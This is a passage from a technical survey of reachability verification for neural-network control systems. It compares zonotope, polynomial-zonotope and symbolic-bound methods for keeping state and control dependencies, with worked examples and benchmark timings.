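Tools that verify physical systems with neural controllers usually deal with continuous network outputs. They compute the set of states the system can reach, one control step at a time. Each step requires computing the set of possible network outputs and then their effect on the physical state. Many research groups have combined two existing analysers to do this. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) surveys these tools according to how they treat the dependence between state and control.

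They list three combinations of tools that lose the dependence between the network's inputs and outputs whenever the analysis switches from one tool to the other. The first describes the physical system with polytopes and bounds the network's output with a tool called Sherlock. The second, NNV, combines the reachability tool CORA with a network analysis based on star sets, which describe a set using variables that satisfy linear constraints. The third combines validated simulation of the physical system with network analysers such as DeepPoly. Star sets and DeepPoly both track relations inside the network, but as in the Racetrack study, the link between inputs and outputs is still lost when the result is passed to the other tool.

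Other tools keep the link between the network's inputs and outputs for longer. One method uses CROWN to derive linear bounds on the network's output and solves a linear program for each step. This preserves the dependence between state and control within a step, but not from one step to the next. Sherlock can also replace the whole network with a polynomial plus an error interval, and ReachNN takes a similar approach. The polynomial still contains the state variables, so it keeps the link. But Trapiello and colleagues point out that these methods scale poorly with the number of network inputs and need a separate calculation for every output.

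*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) tries to improve the exchange between the two analysers. Its tool describes the physical state with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, and analyses the network with zonotopes. In general, neither form converts exactly into the other, and converting through a plain box in every control step soon adds so much error that the result is useless. The tool therefore uses a restricted type of zonotope that converts exactly into a Taylor model. This type has at most two generators per dimension, half of them parallel to the axes.

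In each control step, the algorithm encloses the current Taylor model in such a zonotope, runs the network analysis, and converts the resulting set of controls into a new Taylor model. It then appends this to the Taylor model of the state that it kept from before the analysis. Keeping the old model preserves the relations among the state variables, and the zonotope preserves linear relations among several controls. With this interface, the implementation was the first to analyse all benchmark problems of an annual competition for such systems.

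The remedy is still partial because the Taylor model for the controls uses different unknowns from those of the state. Trapiello and colleagues also note that the interface retains linear dependence when it converts sets, but loses the dependence between the network's input and output. For the controller u(x) = −x and the update next(x) = x + u(x)/2 from the previous section, separate unknowns for x and u would again give [−3/2, 3/2] instead of [−1/2, 1/2]. The competition results suggest that many practical problems can be solved despite this loss.

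There is some evidence that losing these dependencies may slow verification. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses one kind of set, the polynomial zonotope, for both the network and the physical system. It describes all variables by polynomials in common unknowns. On the TORA benchmark with a ReLU controller, their tool took 13 seconds, compared with 2,040 seconds for JuliaReach, the toolbox that contains the algorithm of Schilling and colleagues. On a model of a small vehicle, the times were 3 and 93 seconds. But both tools took 1 second on a single pendulum, and JuliaReach was faster on a cruise-control problem. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's slower results to the dependencies it loses when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. The comparison can't isolate that cause, since the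 tools differ in other ways and the JuliaReach times come from an earlier publication.

### What a boundary needs in order to keep the link

If the program analyser describes x using a certain unknown, the network analyser must describe its result using the same unknown, not a new one with the same range. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows why for systems of the form next(x) = Ax + Bπ(x), where π is a ReLU network and A and B are matrices. Computing the sets for Ax and Bπ(x) separately and adding them gives a set that is too large. The paper proves that adding the coefficients of the shared unknowns instead gives the exact set, provided the network analysis is also exact.

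In the feedback example, x = ξ and u = −ξ with ξ in [−1, 1], so next(x) = ξ − ξ/2 = ξ/2, which gives the correct range [−1/2, 1/2]. Kochdumper and colleagues apply the same principle when they combine the state and control sets by lining up the coefficients of the same unknowns. The exactness in Zhang and Xu's theorem can require a lot of computation, because an exact network analysis has to split the set at unstable units.

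The network analysis must also return a constraint on inputs and outputs jointly. For the running program, it could return

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

These three inequalities describe the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line of possible pairs, and it has a quarter of the area of the rectangle. Zhang and Xu use the same kind of triangle for each unstable unit in their faster, approximate analysis. If the program's domain can store linear constraints, step 5 of the transfer rule adds them to the state without any further change. The last line of the program then gives

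d = y − x ≥ 0 and d = y − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2 ≤ 1,

so the range is [0, 1], which is exact. The interval for y has not changed at all.

Returning such a constraint may not require a new network analyser. Schilling and colleagues consider it a minor modification for existing tools to "expose the complete set information". Some loss is unavoidable if the analysers can exchange only one simple set. The bent line is not convex, so no single list of linear constraints can describe it exactly. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that some networks use in place of ReLU, has a similar limit. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the set of pairs of an input and its sigmoid value over an interval. They therefore use a polynomial in the shared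 unknowns and confine the loss to a certified error term.

The interface must also preserve links to variables that the network does not read. Suppose the program sets p := 3 − x, calls the network on x alone, and then computes p + y. The true range is [3, 4], because p + y = 3 + (y − x). Separate intervals give [2, 4] + [0, 1] = [2, 5]. A domain that keeps the equation p = 3 − x after the call can combine it with the triangle to get [3, 4]. The interface must therefore intersect the network's result with the old state, as the rule of Christakis and colleagues does, rather than build a new state from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

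An analysis has to keep such links beyond the next line of the program. Trapiello and colleagues consider a controller whose output u stays fixed for two time steps, with x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u. If x(0) and u both lie in [−1, 1], bounding each variable with a separate interval gives [−2, 2] after one step and [−3, 3] after two. But u cancels in the second step, so x(2) equals x(0) and lies in [−1, 1]. An analysis can find this tighter bound only if its description of x(1) still records how x(1) depends on u.

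## Zonotopes: noise symbols shared by program and network

Affine arithmetic links variables by giving every unknown a name. Each unknown becomes a noise symbol ε₁, ε₂, and so on, with a value somewhere in [−1, 1]. The analysis then describes each program variable by an affine form,

x = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + ... + aₙεₙ,

where a₀, ..., aₙ are fixed numbers. Each symbol can push x up or down by the size of its coefficient, so the range of x is a₀ ± (|a₁| + ... + |aₙ|). If x can be anywhere in [2, 4], its form is 3 + ε₁. Two variables whose forms share a symbol vary together.

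This solves an earlier example, in which x lies in [2, 4], y lies in [3, 5] and the program sets w := x + y. The forms are x = 3 + ε₁, y = 4 + ε₂ and w = 7 + ε₁ + ε₂. Subtracting x from w cancels ε₁ and leaves 4 + ε₂, so w − x lies in [3, 5]. This bound is exact, whereas intervals gave [1, 7].

A zonotope is the set of joint values that several affine forms can take when they share the same symbols. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, use the pair

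x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄ and y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

Here x lies in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14], and the possible pairs fill an eight-sided polygon centred on (20, 10). Using only the separate ranges, we can bound x − 2y by [−17, 17]. If we subtract the affine forms instead, ε₁ cancels, and x − 2y = −2ε₂ + 2ε₃ + 5ε₄ lies in [−9, 9].

### Why affine steps lose nothing

To pass a zonotope through a network layer, the analysis collects the constants of all the forms in a vector c and the coefficients in a matrix R, with one column, called a generator, per symbol. The layer Wx + b turns c into Wc + b and R into WR. A program assignment such as z := x + y or z := 3x similarly adds or scales rows of coefficients. Goubault and Putot prove that such assignments introduce no over-approximation.

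Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, state a stronger property for network layers. Fixing some of the noise symbols at chosen values has the same effect before the layer as after it. The result is therefore exact for each value of the input as well as for the whole set, which a later line of the program needs if it uses the input again.

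Exact affine steps also remove the wrapping effect from the rotating square. Its coordinates are initially 0.05ε₁ and 0.05ε₂, and each turn multiplies the matrix of coefficients by a rotation matrix. After eight turns of 45 degrees, the matrix returns to its original value and the width is again 0.1, compared with 1.6 for upright boxes.

### The rule for an unstable ReLU

Only unstable ReLU units need an approximation, since the others are linear on the whole set. If the input v of a unit ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, no affine form in the existing symbols is exact. The analysis therefore uses

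y = λv + μ + γη,

where λ is a slope, μ a constant and η a fresh noise symbol that covers the error.

To choose these numbers, consider the gap ReLU(v) − λv for a slope between 0 and 1. It is 0 at v = 0 and grows in both directions, to −λl at the left end and (1 − λ)u at the right end. The pairs (v, y) therefore fit into a parallelogram with two sides of slope λ, whose height is the larger of these two numbers and whose area is that height times u − l. As λ rises, the first number grows and the second shrinks, so the height is smallest when they are equal:

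−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l). Since the gap runs from 0 up to this value, half of it goes into the constant and half into the fresh symbol:

y = λv + μ + μη, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Slopes below 0 or above 1 only make the parallelogram taller. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) derive this rule in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* by minimising the parallelogram's area. Trapiello and colleagues get the same numbers by minimising γ, the coefficient of η, which is equivalent because the area is 2γ(u − l).

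In the running program x = ε, so l = −1 and u = 1. The slope is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, which gives

y = 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η,

d = y − x = −0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η, which lies in [−0.5, 1].

The upper bound is exact, and the width is 1.5, half that of the interval result [−1, 2]. But the lower bound is 0.5 too low, because the parallelogram contains the point x = 1, y = 0.5, which the network cannot produce. Adding the constraint y ≥ 0 would not exclude this point. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent the triangle from the previous section, which gave [0, 1].

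The range of y alone has become worse. The form allows any value in [−0.5, 1], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1]. Other slopes shift the balance between a tight range for y and a tight link to x:

| Slope | Form of y | Area | Range of y | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 0.5η | 2 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| 1/2 | 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η | 1 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 1 | ε + 0.5 + 0.5η | 2 | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |

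Slope 0 drops ε and reproduces interval analysis. Slope 1 has twice the minimal area and gives a loose range for y, but its range for d is exact because the program then subtracts x. The slope with minimal area is a sensible default for analysing the network alone, but the best slope for a program depends on what the program does with y afterwards.

For the two-unit layer from the first section, where the program computes v − 2w, the minimal-area rule gives v = 3.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and w = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25η. Then v − 2w = 3 + 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5η, which lies in [1, 5]. The true range is [2, 5] and intervals give [0, 5], so the shared symbols remove half the error.

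Input splitting also works much better with zonotopes. If we cut [−1, 1] at 0, the unit is stable on both halves, so y equals 0 on the left half and x on the right. These two cells give the bound [0, 1] for d, which intervals cannot reach with any finite number of cells.

### Equal sets and equal symbols

A zonotope can be read as a set of points or as a list of expressions in named symbols. Trapiello and colleagues show the difference with two variables that both have the range [−1, 1]. Subtracting one set from the other gives [−2, 2]. If both variables are the same symbol s₁, subtracting the expressions gives s₁ − s₁ = 0, even though each variable's set is still [−1, 1].

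A network analyser therefore has to return the name of each generator's noise symbol along with its value. Suppose it analyses the running program's network with zonotopes and returns centre 0.25 and generators 0.5 and 0.25 for y, without naming their symbols. The program analyser must then treat the symbols as new unknowns, and the subtraction gives [−0.5, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1.5, 2], which is wider than the [−1, 2] from plain intervals.

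Trapiello and colleagues therefore store each description as a symbolic zonotope, which consists of a centre, a matrix and a list of integer identifiers, one for each column of the matrix. Before adding two symbolic zonotopes, the analysis sorts the symbols into those in both, those only in the first and those only in the second, and fills the missing columns with zeros. In the running program, x has the coefficients (1, 0) and y has (0.5, 0.25) for the symbols (ε, η), so y − x has (−0.5, 0.25).

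Each fresh symbol needs a unique identifier. Suppose the program has a second random variable z = ε₂, independent of x, and the network analyser also labels its error symbol ε₂. The expression y − z/4 then simplifies to 0.25 + 0.5ε₁, which has an upper bound of 0.75. This bound is false because the expression equals 1.25 when x = 1 and z = −1, whereas losing a real link would only widen the bound. Trapiello and colleagues use a central service that hands out unique identifiers. A program analyser and a network analyser that exchange symbols would need to share such a service.

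An analysis can also keep only some of the links. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) shows that renaming some of the symbols before adding two sets gives a result between the exact sum and the usual sum, which drops all dependencies.

### Describing a function instead of a set

Goubault and Putot developed their method for ordinary programs, years before the work on networks. In their main example, a function f returns x + 1 if x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise, and the caller computes f(x) − x for x in [−1, 1]. The true result is always 1 or −1. Their analysis represents x as ε₁ and, after merging the two branches, f(x) as ε₁ + η₁. Subtracting x cancels ε₁ and leaves η₁, so the result lies in [−1, 1].

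They then construct a second zonotope around the same pairs of input and output, with half the area of the first. It introduces new symbols η₂ and η₃ and describes the pairs by x = −0.5η₂ − 0.5η₃ and f(x) = −1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃. The caller, however, still describes its own copy of x by ε₁, so the subtraction gives

−1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃ − ε₁, which lies in [−3, 3].

Plain intervals give the same [−3, 3]. The smaller set is better as geometry but has lost its link to the program's input.

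Set inclusion is therefore too weak a test for replacing one zonotope with another. The forms ε₁ and −ε₁ both describe [−1, 1], but if x = ε₁, replacing the second x in x − x with −ε₁ gives 2x instead of 0. Goubault and Putot distinguish central symbols, which stand for inputs and for errors of nonlinear arithmetic, from perturbation symbols, which cover uncertainty about the path taken. One zonotope may replace another only if its perturbation terms are large enough to cover every change in the coefficients of the central symbols. This condition, stricter than set inclusion, guarantees that all later computations remain sound.

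An analysis can also use the form f(x) = x + η₁ as a summary of f, reusing it at each call instead of analysing the code again. Network calls can be summarised in the same way. For any x in [−1, 1], the network in the running example satisfies y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25η, so an analyser can insert this equation at every call with an input in that range, using a fresh η each time. FLUCTUAT, an analyser for industrial-size programs, uses an earlier version of Goubault and Putot's domain. Program analysis and network analysis thus already shared the same algebra, and joining them mainly requires that they use the same noise symbols.

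Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, give a general test for this property. They call an operation dependency-preserving if inserting particular values of the symbols into its result still gives a set that contains the correct answer for those values. Intervals have no symbols to insert values for. Describing a polytope by weighted averages of its corners supplies parameters, but the first nonlinear step breaks the link. For example, on the segment from −1 to 3, the point 2 has weights 1/4 and 3/4. The function 2x² maps the segment to [0, 18], where the same weights give 13.5, but the true value at 2 is 8. For zonotopes, linear maps, sums, products of sets and quadratic maps are all dependency-preserving.

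Sharing noise symbols lets us bound d over part of the input range without repeating the analysis. To restrict the running example to x in [−1, 0], we substitute ε = −0.5 + 0.5ε′ into the form of d and get 0.5 − 0.25ε′ + 0.25η. Its range, [0, 1], is exact for those inputs. For x in [0, 1], the corresponding substitution gives [−0.5, 0.5], although the true value is 0, so a fresh analysis of that half would still help.

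### Symbolic zonotopes in a control loop

Trapiello and colleagues apply symbolic zonotopes to physical systems with neural controllers. If the state has symbols s_I, their analysis of the network returns the control in the form

u = c + G·s_I + H·s_J,

where s_J are the error symbols that the network's units add. The matrix G holds the linear part of the dependence on the state, and H holds the rest. The next step of the physical system then uses both x and u with their symbols intact.

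They work through a small system with next(x) = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where x lies in [0, 1] and w is a disturbance in [−1, 1]. The analysis has x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁, encloses sin(x) by 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄, and gets u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂ from the network. Combining these gives

next(x) = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅,

with the range [−0.1, 0.8]. Part of the control cancels part of the sine because both contain s₁. If the symbols had different names, the range would be [−0.5, 1.2], almost twice as wide.

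They test the method on discrete-time versions of problems from the 2021 edition of an annual competition for such systems, using an ordinary laptop and at most 200 symbols. After each network call, the control stays constant for one or more time steps.

| System | Hidden units | Time steps | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 50 | 20 | 0.071 s | proved |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 1,000 | 0.111 s | proved from 0.516 s on (required from 0.5 s) |
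| TORA | 300 | 20 | 0.036 s | violation shown |
| TORA | 300 | 2,000 | 0.182 s | proved |
| TORA | 300 | 20,000 | 1.515 s | proved |
| Unicycle car | 500 | 50 | 0.37 s | proved |
| Unicycle car | 500 | 10,000 | 21.40 s | proved |
| Cruise control | 100 | 50 | 0.095 s | proved |
| Cruise control | 100 | 5,000 | 0.439 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 20 | 0.251 s | violation shown |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 1,000 | 2.113 s | violation shown |
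| Double pendulum, wider start | 50 | 20 | – | undecided |

TORA is a cart with a rotating weight. Its longest run covers 20,000 steps but calls the network only 20 times, so each control value is held for 1,000 steps. Renaming the control's symbols at every step would treat that one value as 1,000 separate unknowns. The symbolic method handles all the steps in 1.5 seconds without splitting the initial set. These are good results for a linear method, but they apply to the discretised models and guarantee nothing about the continuous systems behind them.

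The undecided problem starts from a wider set, and the accumulated error symbols make its bounds too loose. Trapiello and colleagues solve it by splitting the initial set 19 times, which takes 5.12 seconds in total. The final form contains a column for each initial symbol, so the algorithm can compare the columns and split the input whose column has grown most relative to its original size.

To test these choices, they compared the algorithm with all possible sequences of cuts on a small network that models a robot arm. For one safety limit, the algorithm needed 8 cuts. No sequence of fewer than 7 was enough, and only 18 of about 55,000 sequences of 7 worked. A uniform grid doesn't choose its cuts this way, which matters more as the number of inputs grows.

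### The price of keeping every symbol

Each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, and each symbol adds a column to every later matrix product. DeepZ, the tool in which Singh and colleagues implemented the ReLU rule, takes longer on larger input sets because more units become unstable. It still proved 97% of the properties tested on a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units, trained to be easy to verify, taking 133 seconds on average. It also proved as many properties as Fast-Lin, an earlier linear method, and was up to 2.5 times faster.

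In a program with a loop, the symbols from every call accumulate. TORA's controller could add 300 symbols per call, or 6,000 over 20 calls, if all its units were unstable. Trapiello and colleagues avoid this by reducing the description to 200 symbols after each step. They replace the symbols that least affect the current state with new independent ones that cover the same amount of variation.

*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) uses a domain in which each variable has some shared noise symbols and one private error term. To remove a shared symbol, the analysis adds the absolute value of its coefficient in each variable to that variable's private term. This reduction keeps every variable's range but discards the dependence that the symbol created between variables.

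In the running program, removing η after the network call loses no precision, because only y uses it. Removing ε still leaves x in [−1, 1] and y in [−0.5, 1], but d widens from [−0.5, 1] to [−1.5, 2]. Checking only the ranges of x and y would not reveal this loss. How much precision is lost by dropping a symbol depends on how many variables share it and on whether a later line combines them.

Ranking symbols by their current size can therefore select the wrong ones for reduction, because a symbol with small coefficients may matter later if the program multiplies the variables it appears in by large numbers or subtracts two large quantities that nearly cancel. Trapiello and colleagues exempt the initial symbols from reduction when they want to split the input, even if those symbols have become small.

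Mirman and colleagues also use the reverse operation, which turns private error terms into symbols that later variables can share. This leaves the set of possible values unchanged but makes the analysis of the following layers more precise. They use both operations while training networks, adding symbols where precision matters and removing them where they require too much computation.

Reducing the number of generators sometimes has little effect on the result. Xie and Alanwar find that in networks with 200 tanh units per layer, each layer adds about 200 generators. Keeping only 128 generators lost at most 1.3 percentage points of the certified input area, because the removed generators were tiny.

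Fresh symbols can also lose the link between two runs of a network. Suppose a program calls the running example's network twice on the same x. The two results are 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η₁ and 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η₂. Their difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is half as wide as the interval result, but the true difference is 0. Using the same η in both calls would be sound here, since the error is a function of x and x has not changed.

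Athavale and colleagues need a more general solution because they compare runs on slightly different inputs. They use a third zonotope to track the difference between the runs, update it layer by layer, and align the symbols across all three zonotopes. They note that without this alignment, the bound on the difference would be no better than the one obtained by subtracting two separate zonotopes. Their tool verifies networks with up to 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 for the previous method for the same property.

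### Products and curves

A product of two affine forms contains squares and cross terms, which an affine form cannot represent. Goubault and Putot's simple rule keeps the linear part of the product and puts everything else into a fresh symbol. Trapiello and colleagues use a sharper rule. Since ε² lies in [0, 1], they replace it with 0.5 + 0.5η′, where η′ is a fresh symbol, which adds half of each squared term's coefficient to the constant.

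In the controller example, with force u = −x and velocity x = ε, the sharper rule gives the power u·x = −ε² as −0.5 − 0.5η′, which lies in [−1, 0]. The analysis therefore proves that the controller never adds energy, which separate intervals could not show. The simpler rule would give [−1, 1]. For p := x·y in the running program, the sharper rule gives 0.25 + 0.25ε + 0.5η′, with range [−0.5, 1]. The exact range is [0, 1], and intervals gave [−1, 1].

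The new form of ε² has the right range but no longer contains ε, so the analysis can't use the link between x² and x when a later line combines them. A network can cause the same loss without any multiplication. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. The minimal-area rule gives 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η₁ for the first unit and −0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η₂ for the second. In their sum ε cancels, leaving 0.5 + 0.25η₁ + 0.25η₂. The range [0, 1] is exact, but |x| − x gets the bounds [−1, 2], no better than subtracting the separate ranges of |x| and x. The link is lost because affine forms store linear trends, and |x| has no linear trend on [−1, 1].

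Polynomial zonotopes preserve more of the dependence between variables by allowing powers and products of noise symbols. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduces a version with two kinds of symbols, called dependent and independent factors. Each dependent factor has its own identifier and may appear in several terms, raised to any whole-number power. Each independent factor appears in only one term, and only linearly. Calculations with the dependent part are exact but slow, while those with the independent part are fast but often approximate. Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, so the domain represents a program's multiplications exactly, as long as the number of terms remains manageable.

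ReLU still needs an approximation, but a parabola fits it better than a line. On [−1, 1], Trapiello and colleagues' quadratic rule gives

y = 0.5ε² + 0.5ε + 1/16 + η/16.

The error symbol has a coefficient of 1/16 instead of 1/4. In general, they prove that the coefficient is at most 3/8 of the linear rule's, if neither |l| nor u is more than twice the other. For the running program,

d = 0.5ε² − 0.5ε + 1/16 + η/16, which lies in [−1/8, 9/8].

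The lower bound is much better than the zonotope's −0.5, but the upper bound is slightly worse than its exact value of 1. For the |x| network, the quadratic rule bounds |x| − x within [−1/4, 9/4], while the exact range is [0, 2], so the parabola recovers most of the link that the linear form lost.

Bounding a polynomial's range brings back the original problem, because ε now occurs in several terms. If we bound 0.5ε² and 0.5ε separately, the range for d becomes [−1/2, 9/8], which is worse than the zonotope's. Trapiello and colleagues suggest splitting the symbols' ranges or using numerical optimisation when this quick bound is too loose. Polynomials therefore preserve more links than linear forms, but getting a tight range from them takes more computation. The exact range of a linear form is its constant term plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients.

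### Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials

For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an analysis with polynomial zonotopes approximates the function with a polynomial and adds a guaranteed bound on the error. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at the midpoint of the input range. Xie and Alanwar use a Chebyshev polynomial, which matches the function at points spread across the range. They change nothing else, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of polynomial.

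They prove that raising the degree cannot make the Taylor method accurate on every range. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is 0 at the complex numbers x = ±iπ. Its Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only within distance π of 0. On a wider range, adding terms eventually makes the error larger. Chebyshev polynomials converge on any real interval that doesn't contain such points, though the degree needed grows roughly in proportion to the interval's width.

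The largest errors on [−4, 4], which extends beyond π, follow this pattern:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Xie and Alanwar also measured the widest range around 0 on which each method can guarantee an error below one millionth. At degree 32, the range extends to about 2.1 on either side of 0 with Taylor polynomials, within 2% of the theoretical prediction, and to about 5.1 with Chebyshev polynomials. The Chebyshev range passes π at about degree 20.

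The limit is tighter for a sharper sigmoid. For 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), the distance from 0 to the nearest pole is πτ, so a gate that switches ten times as abruptly allows a Taylor range one tenth as wide. The limit is tightest at the switching point, so if a program uses such a gate to choose between two control modes, the Taylor method works worst on states where the choice is uncertain.

In complete control loops the difference is much smaller. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did for a pendulum and for two systems with a rational or sigmoid term. The largest gains were on TORA, when smooth controllers replaced the ReLU controller. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor method could handle initial sets up to 76.2 times the published width, and the Chebyshev method up to 102.2 times. With the tanh controller, the limits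 were 108 and 181 times. Doubling the Taylor degree did not help with the sigmoid controller.

At the published width, both methods proved every specification and their sets agreed to eight digits. The choice of method therefore matters only for sets much wider than these benchmarks require. For systems whose equations are polynomials, neither approximation is used, so the results are identical bit for bit. For sines and exponentials, the gain in width is at most a factor of 2. ReLU networks gain nothing, because a ReLU has a corner instead of singularities in the complex plane. On single ReLU layers, Chebyshev polynomials did slightly worse.

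The size of the gain also depends on how tightly the Taylor method bounds its error. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, the closed-loop advantage was 1.33 to 1.38. It fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after they tightened the Taylor error bounds, which had been 9 to 30 times too large for the sigmoid terms.

A lost link again limits both methods in the loops. The implementation stores the approximation errors as a box after each step, which loses the relationships between errors in different variables. For the system with the sigmoid gate, the true set of states shrinks to a point, but at high polynomial degrees both computed sets grow without limit once that box is about 1 unit wide. A better polynomial cannot prevent this growth, but Xie and Alanwar expect that carrying the errors forward in a rotated coordinate system, instead of an upright box, would.

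## Symbolic linear bounds and DeepPoly

Zonotopes link variables through noise symbols that the analysis introduces. An analysis can also describe a variable directly in terms of other program variables. After w := x + y, it records that w equals x + y. When a later line computes w − x, the analysis substitutes x + y for w and simplifies the result to y, which gives the exact range without noise symbols.

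Miné's *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* (2007) developed this idea for ordinary programs. One of its two techniques, linearisation, rewrites an expression as a weighted sum of variables, so that 3x − x becomes 2x before any interval arithmetic. The weights may be intervals, so the method can handle a product by replacing one factor with its range and keeping the other as a variable. For p := x·y in the running program, it can write p = [0, 1]·x. The range of p is then [−1, 1], no tighter than before. But p − x becomes [−1, 0]·x, which also lies in [−1, 1], while subtracting the separate ranges gives [−2, 2].

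The other technique, symbolic constant propagation, stores the expression last assigned to each variable and substitutes it into later lines. In Miné's example, x lies in [−10, 20], the program sets y := x, and if y ≤ 0 it sets y := −x. The final value of y is |x|, which lies in [0, 20]. Plain intervals give [−20, 20], because the test y ≤ 0 does not narrow the range of x. If the analysis substitutes x for y in the test, x narrows to [−10, 0] on that branch and the final range of y is exact.

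Miné tested both techniques in Astrée, an analyser that looks for possible run-time errors in flight-control software. On a 400,000-line program, the number of alarms fell from 282 to 0. The analysis took about 14 hours instead of 22 because it converged in fewer iterations with tighter ranges.

This method fails on a ReLU, which in program code is a branch that sets y := x if x is positive and y := 0 otherwise. Where the branches meet, Miné's rule keeps a stored expression only if both branches have the same one. One branch has x and the other has 0, so the analysis drops both and keeps only the interval [0, 1] for y. The next line again gives d the range [−1, 2].

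### What forward methods do at an unstable ReLU

Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so substitution can still remove much of the error. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that bounds each unit below and above by linear expressions in the network's inputs. It passes these expressions forward layer by layer. A negative weight swaps the lower and upper expressions, as in interval arithmetic.

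The ReluVal paper's example is a small steering network with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Its two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which does not prove that the steering angle stays below a limit of 20. Both hidden units are always positive, so ReluVal can keep their expressions and subtract them to get x + 2y, which has the range [6, 16].

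At an unstable unit, ReluVal concretises. It replaces the lower expression with 0, and it replaces the upper expression with its largest value unless that expression is positive on the whole input set. In the running program, the unit's input is x, which can be negative, so y becomes the plain interval [0, 1]. This one unstable unit is enough to lose the link between x and y, and d gets [−1, 2].

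ReluVal compensates by splitting the inputs. In the running program, one cut at 0 makes the unit stable on both sides. Splitting also worked well on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs each. On these networks, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier solver-based verifier, and took under 4 hours to prove one property that Reluplex had not settled after 5 days.

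*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind DeepSymbol, one of the two network analysers in the Racetrack study. At an unstable unit, the method introduces a new symbol s for the output, ranging from 0 to the unit's upper bound. In the running program, y = s with s in [0, 1], so d = s − x lies in [−1, 2]. This method too loses the link between y and x, but later lines that use y more than once share the symbol s, so its contributions can cancel.

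In one of their examples, x lies in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], and the output is 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y). The ReLU is unstable, and the fresh symbol gives the range [20, 27], while the true range is [21.5, 26]. The minimal-area zonotope rule from the previous section gives [21.2, 26.4], because it keeps the trend of ReLU(x − y) as well as its range.

A theorem in the same paper states that boxes with symbolic propagation are more precise than zonotopes on fully connected ReLU networks. This does not conflict with the result above, because the proof assumes a zonotope analysis that discards all relations at an unstable unit, and the minimal-area rule keeps some of them.

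Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, keeps a linear expression even at unstable units. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, use two parallel lines. If the unit's input is v and ranges over [l, u], they are

u/(u − l)·v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u/(u − l)·(v − l).

For the running program, this gives 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, the same parallelogram as the zonotope rule, and d lies in [−0.5, 1]. Wang and colleagues prove that no other lines have a smaller maximum distance from the ReLU. In the example, the distance is at most 1/2, compared with 1 for ReluVal's constants. On average, the new rule removed about 60% more overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

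As with the zonotope, the range of y gets looser, from ReluVal's [0, 1] to [−0.5, 1].

A slightly longer program brings out another difference. Let it continue with a := y + x and e := a − d. Since d = y − x, the value of e is always 2x, with the range [−2, 2]. If each method also analyses these program lines, the results are:

| Method | Description of y | Range of d | Range of e |
|---|---|---|---|
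| Intervals | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−3, 3] |
| ReluVal | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−3, 3] |
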